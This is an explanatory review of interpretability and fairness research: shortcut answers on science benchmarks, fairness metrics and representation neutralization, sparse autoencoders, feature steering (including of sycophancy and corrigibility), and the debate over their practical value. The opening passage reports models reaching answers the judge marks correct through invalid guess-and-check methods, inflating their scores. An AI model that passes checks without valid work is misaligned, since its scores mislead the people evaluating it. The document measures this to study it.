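*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on hard science problems and looked for correct answers reached without a valid derivation. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until a set matched. Depending on the model, such methods produced 8.2 to 44.1 per cent of the answers marked correct. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1 per cent and Kimi K3 46.9, but excluding these answers lowered the scores to 38.0 and 41.7, putting Kimi K3 ahead. The automatic judge's verdicts matched those of human experts on only about 75 per cent of solutions, so a gap of a few points between two models is uncertain.

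This is a looser sense of "shortcut" than Du's. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a definition closer to his, counting reasoning as a shortcut only if its answer passes when a hint or loophole is present and fails when it is removed. The search for primes would not qualify, because it finds the right primes.

The recent studies support the article's warning that a high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, but not its claim that harder language tasks are "nearly impossible" for models trained only on data. Kimi K3 solved over 40 per cent of a set of hard science problems, even when the answers the judge rejected are not counted.

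Shortcuts can also produce false statements that are hard to detect. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers trained models on data that linked certain family names to personal attributes. The models confidently gave false answers that matched these links, so detectors that look for low confidence missed them. This fits Du's earlier observation that shortcuts make models overconfident.

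### Measuring unfairness

Surnames are also a common cue in unfair decisions. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness in Deep Learning* that leaving race out of a loan model's input is not enough, because surnames and postcodes can reveal it. They recommend using feature attribution to find such inputs, then changing them to see whether the prediction changes. The second step matters because attribution scores alone are poor predictors of the effect of a change.

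Whether a model is unfair depends on the measure. Demographic parity requires it to give the favourable outcome to the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to accept the same share of qualified people in each group (the true positive rate) and the same share of unqualified people in each group (the false positive rate).

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 90 people. It satisfies equalized odds, since the true positive rate is 100 per cent and the false positive rate is zero for both groups. But it approves half as many people from B as from A, so the parity ratio is 0.5 instead of 1. To reach parity without refusing anyone who would repay, the lender has to approve 30 people from B who would not. The false positive rate for B is then 30 out of 70, or 43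 per cent, while for A it is still zero.

Two measures of fairness, parity and the gap in true positive rates, can conflict even when the model makes no mistakes. Du and colleagues conclude that each application needs its own measure. In practice, they found that giving training examples different weights improved parity on an income dataset from 0.347 to 0.654 but slightly widened the gap in true positive rates. Another method improved both measures.

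In *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2022) say the choice of fairness measure depends on what a medical system does. They favour equal allocation, which includes demographic parity, when a system distributes something scarce or when past decisions have distorted the records it learns from. For example, if doctors referred too few women from one group for a procedure, a model that accurately reproduces the records will also refer too few of them. They favour equal performance, which includes equalized odds, when accuracy matters most, as in diagnosis. They also warn that a model can achieve equalized odds by becoming less accurate for the better-served group, without helping anyone. In their view, too few medical studies check which measure a proposed remedy improves.

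### Representation neutralization

*Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) treats unfairness as a shortcut inside the network and proposes a method, RNF, to reduce it. The paper divides a network into an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classification head, which turns the representation into a prediction. Earlier methods tried to remove information about sex or race from the representation, but this is difficult and can also remove useful information. RNF leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains the head to ignore sex and race.

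It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network normally, then freeze the encoder.
2. Pair each training example with one that has the same correct label but belongs to the other group.
3. Average the two representations, and average the original network's predicted probabilities for the two examples after softening them.
4. Train the head to produce the averaged probabilities from the averaged representation.

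In a simplified example, a woman and a man who both have high incomes are represented as (5, −1) and (5, 1), where the first number reflects education and the second reflects sex. Averaging the two gives (5, 0), which keeps education and cancels sex. If the original network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for a high income, the target is their average, 0.7.

Training only on averages does not determine what the head will predict for an actual man or woman. RNF therefore adds a penalty if the output changes as the representation moves from the midpoint towards either person's. A stronger penalty makes the model fairer but usually less accurate.

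Many datasets don't record which group each person belongs to, so RNF can also use estimated groups. To estimate them, Du and colleagues train another network with a loss function that exaggerates bias by giving more weight to examples the network already predicts well. Among people with the favourable label, they assign those with confident predictions to the privileged group and the rest to the other group. For the unfavourable label they do the reverse. The estimates must be rough, because on the income data the average predicted probability of a high income was only 0.078 higher for men than for women with the same true label.

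They tested RNF on three datasets. On Adult, the network predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, and the groups are men and women. On MEPS, a US medical survey, it predicts high use of care, and the groups are white and non-white people. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it predicts whether someone has wavy hair, and the groups are again men and women.

On MEPS, which has the most complete results, RNF with guessed groups reduced the equalized-odds gap from −0.210 to −0.099, where zero is ideal and a negative value means the non-white group gets the favourable prediction less often. Accuracy fell from 86.2 to 83.9 per cent. The parity ratio rose from 0.866 to either 0.936 or 0.964, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. On Adult, five runs averaged 81.4 per cent accuracy, a parity ratio of 0.923 and a gap of −0.049. RNF did worse on CelebA, leaving a gap of −0.290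 at 66.8 per cent accuracy. Retraining only the last layer reduced the gap to −0.052 but lowered accuracy to 64.1 per cent.

The gap can miss unequal treatment of the groups because it adds the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates and keeps their signs. A model with differences of −0.1 and +0.1 would have a gap of zero.

As with LTGR, some of the benefit doesn't depend on correct labels. Assigning people to groups at random reduced the MEPS gap to −0.163, which was about 40 per cent of the full improvement. Du and colleagues explain that random pairs sometimes combine people from different groups. Using the recorded groups improved the fairness results by a further 10 per cent on average across the datasets. The method that penalised the equalized-odds gap directly did about as well as this version on that gap, but improved parity less.

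On Adult, Du and colleagues also compared the direction in the representation that best separated men from women with the direction that best matched the head's predictions of a high income. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.272 to 0.075 after RNF, so the head was relying much less on information about sex, as intended.

The encoder still contains that information, however, so a new head trained on it could learn the same shortcut again. Du later used sparse autoencoders to remove unwanted features from inside a model. The RNF experiments also correct for only one attribute at a time. Du and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a model that is fair to women overall may still discriminate against African American women or women over 60.

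## Reading the internal features of language models

Representation neutralization retrained the part of a network that uses a representation without changing the representation. In much of the later work, Du tries to read such representations in language models from their activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. Each number comes from one neuron, so the obvious approach is to study the neurons one at a time and note what makes each one active.

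This often fails because many neurons are active for several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a survey with Du as last author, mention a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. ("Feature" here means a pattern in the activations, such as a topic or a word form, rather than a part of the input.)

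A layer with two neurons could store three features as (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The second neuron is active for the second and third features, so its value alone doesn't show which is present.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For an activation z, Shu and colleagues give its encoder, decoder and training loss as

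h = ReLU(z W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = h W_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α × (sum of the entries of h)

The encoder computes h, which holds one number, called the strength, for each learned feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a row of W_dec, by its strength and adds the results to reconstruct the activation. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the autoencoder for using many features or large strengths. The autoencoder learns many more features than the activation has entries. For Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoders have about 32,000 or 128,000 features, which is 8 or 32 times the length of the activation.

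Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the features are the three above and α is 0.1. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a loss of 0.5. Training therefore pushes it toward using the single feature. That is correct if the text contained only what the second feature represents, but wrong if it contained what the first and third represent together, and the loss is 0.5 in both cases.

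The penalty also makes strengths too low. In the example, a strength of 4.95 gives a loss of 0.4975, slightly lower than the loss for the exact reconstruction. Later designs avoid this, such as the TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths.

### Describing a feature

Training produces thousands of unnamed features, which researchers can describe by their inputs or their outputs. For an input-based description, they search a large collection of text for the passages where a feature is strongest and summarise what those passages have in common. An output-based description lists the words the feature promotes, which researchers find by comparing the feature's direction with the vector the model uses for each word it can output. The two descriptions can differ, since a feature that is active on English requests for translation might promote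 French words. Shu and colleagues report that output-based descriptions look more promising for explaining what a model writes.

Neuronpedia, a public website, uses language models to describe features based on the text that activates them most strongly. Han and colleagues, with Du as corresponding author, built SAGE to test such descriptions. In SAGE, GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a feature from ten passages, then writes new text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right. It accepts, rejects or revises the explanation based on how strongly the feature activates. Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

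Han and colleagues compared the two methods on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Text written from SAGE's explanations activated the feature more reliably in all twelve layers, and in one layer of GPT-OSS-20b the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. But SAGE revises its explanations using almost the same test. The gains were between 0 and 0.18 on a more independent measure, how well an explanation predicts activations on other text, and never exceeded 0.04 for Qwen3-4b.

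### The survey's five challenges

The survey concludes that sparse autoencoders "effectively address" the problem of neurons with several meanings. Its own list of research challenges is less reassuring.

- **Incomplete dictionaries:** Rare concepts may be missing from the learned set, and researchers can't decide in advance what it will contain. An explanation may therefore leave out something the model used.
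- **Weak theory:** The method assumes that concepts are directions in the activations and that they add up. Shu and colleagues say researchers still have to demonstrate this, and meanwhile find the right way to combine features by experiment.
- **Reconstruction error:** The rebuilt activation is never exact. In an OpenAI study, using rebuilt activations hurt performance about as much as cutting the model's pre-training compute to 10 per cent.
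- **Computing cost:** Each layer of each model needs its own autoencoder. For Google's Gemma models, one with 16,400 features took 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train, and one with a million features took 16 billion.
- **Poor contact with older research:** Work on sparse coding and dictionary learning addressed the same problems decades earlier. Researchers who ignore it may rediscover old techniques or overlook well-known baselines.

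Weak baselines later became one of the main criticisms of the field.

### Steering with features

If a feature stands for "translate into French", adding it to a model's activations should make the model translate. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this kind of steering to study how models follow instructions.

They wrote each instruction in six ways, in several languages, so that the results would not depend on one wording. For each instruction they made 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and scored each feature by the share of pairs in which it was active only when the instruction was present. They then took the 15 highest-scoring features, multiplied each one's direction by its average strength, and added the results to the activation in the final layer.

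No single feature was enough to produce a translation, not even one that was most active on passages about translating between languages. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15 and fell as the number approached 30. The best-performing set included the 15th feature, even though it promoted programming terms such as "CloseOperation". A readable description was therefore a poor guide to which features would work.

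He and colleagues report strict accuracy of over 30 per cent across tasks, but their figures for French range from 23 per cent to about 30 per cent. Loose accuracy, which counts partial compliance, was 64 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for what appears to be ordinary prompting. The loose standard is generous enough that one answer passed after introducing a French translation and then continuing in English.

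The experiment is also better evidence of how to influence models than of how they normally follow instructions. Steering worked best in the final layer, just before the model chooses a word. Loose accuracy was only 33 per cent when steering was applied one layer earlier, and steering failed in the layers before that. Adding features that promote French words in the final layer may make the model produce French without the process that an instruction normally starts.

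Other steering methods build a concept vector from labelled examples. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. Linear probing trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights. Both can pick up accidental differences between the examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an autoencoder to reduce this noise. They score each feature as

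|average strength with the concept − average strength without it| / (sum of the two variances)

A feature that averages 2 with the concept and 0.5 without it, with a variance of 0.5 in each group, scores 1.5. One that averages 3 and 1 with variances of 4 scores only 0.25, because its values vary more within each group. The method multiplies the strengths of the top-scoring features by 10 to 100, rebuilds the activations, and adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The researchers then compute the concept vector from these altered activations.

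They tested the vectors on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts per concept. The table shows how much steering raised the percentage of answers with the desired behaviour. Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction, and myopic reward is a preference for immediate rewards.

| Concept | Linear probe | Denoised probe | Difference in means | Denoised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
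| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

Denoising helped in all twelve comparisons, but the gains range from 2 to 16 percentage points, not from 4 to 16 as the paper says. With 50 prompts, that is one to eight answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried up to 35 combinations of the denoised method's two extra settings, the number of features and the multiplier. If they chose the best combination on the same prompts, some of the gain may come from that choice. In a separate test, amplifying the features the method had not selected usually made steering worse, which supports the idea that they contained noise. In some cases it made little difference.

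### Concept depth

Zhao and colleagues steered at late layers because they expected complex concepts to be clearer there. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for such a pattern in *Exploring Concept Depth*, on which Du was the twelfth of 13 authors. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of every layer in nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models. They used the probes to answer yes-or-no questions from nine datasets on facts, emotion and reasoning. If a probe does well at a given layer, the activations there contain the information needed to answer.

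Probes could tell almost perfectly, at early layers, whether a statement put a city in the right country. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated reasoning steps, their accuracy did not reliably exceed 70 per cent at any layer. Within each model family, larger models generally reached higher accuracy, and did so at a relatively earlier layer. Putting a meaningless string before the question, or storing the model's weights with 8 bits each, delayed the rise in accuracy to later layers.

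Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire harder concepts in deeper layers. The argument is partly circular, because they classified a dataset as easy if probes succeeded on it at an early or middle layer. They also measured difficulty by prompting three other models, and those results fit the conclusion less well. The three models averaged 65 per cent on CommonClaim, a set of general-knowledge statements, which made it the second-hardest dataset. Yet probe accuracy on it settled in the early layers, and the paper counts it as easy. The paper counts Counterfact as complex, although the models averaged a higher 71 per cent on it.

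A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The study is therefore better evidence of where information becomes easy to extract than of how a model reaches its answers.

### Does training find the right features?

Du's later papers are more cautious about sparse autoencoders than the 2025 survey. Han and colleagues say that many learned features still have several meanings. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Tang, Saini and colleagues, including Du, explain why this happens even under ideal conditions. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few true features, and prove that an autoencoder can have zero reconstruction error without finding any of them.

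Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder could turn the first into strengths of (2, 1) and the second into (1, 2), and a suitable decoder could recover both exactly. The error is zero, but both learned features are active for each true feature. The theorem leaves out the penalty on strengths, which would raise the loss for some such solutions. But the solution with the lowest penalty may not be the true one, as the earlier example with (3, 4) shows.

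Training can also get stuck, with one learned feature covering two true ones while another is never active. In a related fault called feature absorption, a feature for dogs may stay inactive for Border Collies, for example, because another feature covers that breed. An inactive dog feature therefore doesn't show that the text has nothing to do with dogs.

Tang and colleagues measured these failures on artificial activations built from 1,000 known features. The standard ReLU autoencoder recovered none of them to the required accuracy, while TopK recovered 84.9 per cent. The paper's remedy, feature anchoring, fixes some learned features to known directions during training. It raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6 per cent. The artificial data satisfied the theory's assumptions exactly, but the activations of a real language model may not.

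### The dispute over practical value

Comparisons with simpler methods provide the strongest evidence against the idea that an autoencoder might be useful even if it misses the true features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. In one of these studies, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means vectors taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, compared with 42.3 for vectors computed from autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

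Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that denoising with their autoencoder improved on plain difference-in-means, but by at most eight answers out of 50 and after more tuning. This improvement is too small to outweigh the reasons for trying the direct method first.

Researchers have had a similar argument about classification. Some studies found that classifiers using autoencoder features beat those using ordinary activations. In another study, much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the ordinary classifier a better way to combine activations from different words. Du's survey had warned about this neglect of baselines.

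Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish useful features from faithful ones. In several settings, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those trained on real models, so a good score doesn't prove that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Successful steering doesn't prove it either. In a 2024 experiment, an intervention changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route. The same doubt applies to the translation features in *SAIF*.

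Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe to detect a known property, and with a direct vector to control the output. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when researchers want to explore a model without knowing what they will find, or to ask many questions with the same set of features. Their advice fits the evidence better than the 2025 survey's broader optimism.

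Two leading laboratories have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned to problems with more direct practical value. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components. The Anthropic team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

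This change of priorities is a reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders will soon give a complete account of a model, but it doesn't show that they have no use. Lindsey is more positive about translating internal activity into text, an approach Du also takes in a 2026 paper with Haiyan Zhao.

### Published views on safety

Du's published statements on safety appear in co-written papers and mostly explain why interpretability matters. Shu and colleagues say that understanding a model's mechanisms is crucial for the "safety, reliability, and alignment of increasingly powerful LLM systems". Tang and colleagues call such understanding "essential for safe deployment", though they say in their impact statement that none of the work's possible social consequences needs special mention. The 2023 survey is more specific and recommends explanation tools for audits. The steering experiments come closest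 to alignment research because they are attempts to change sycophancy and corrigibility directly.
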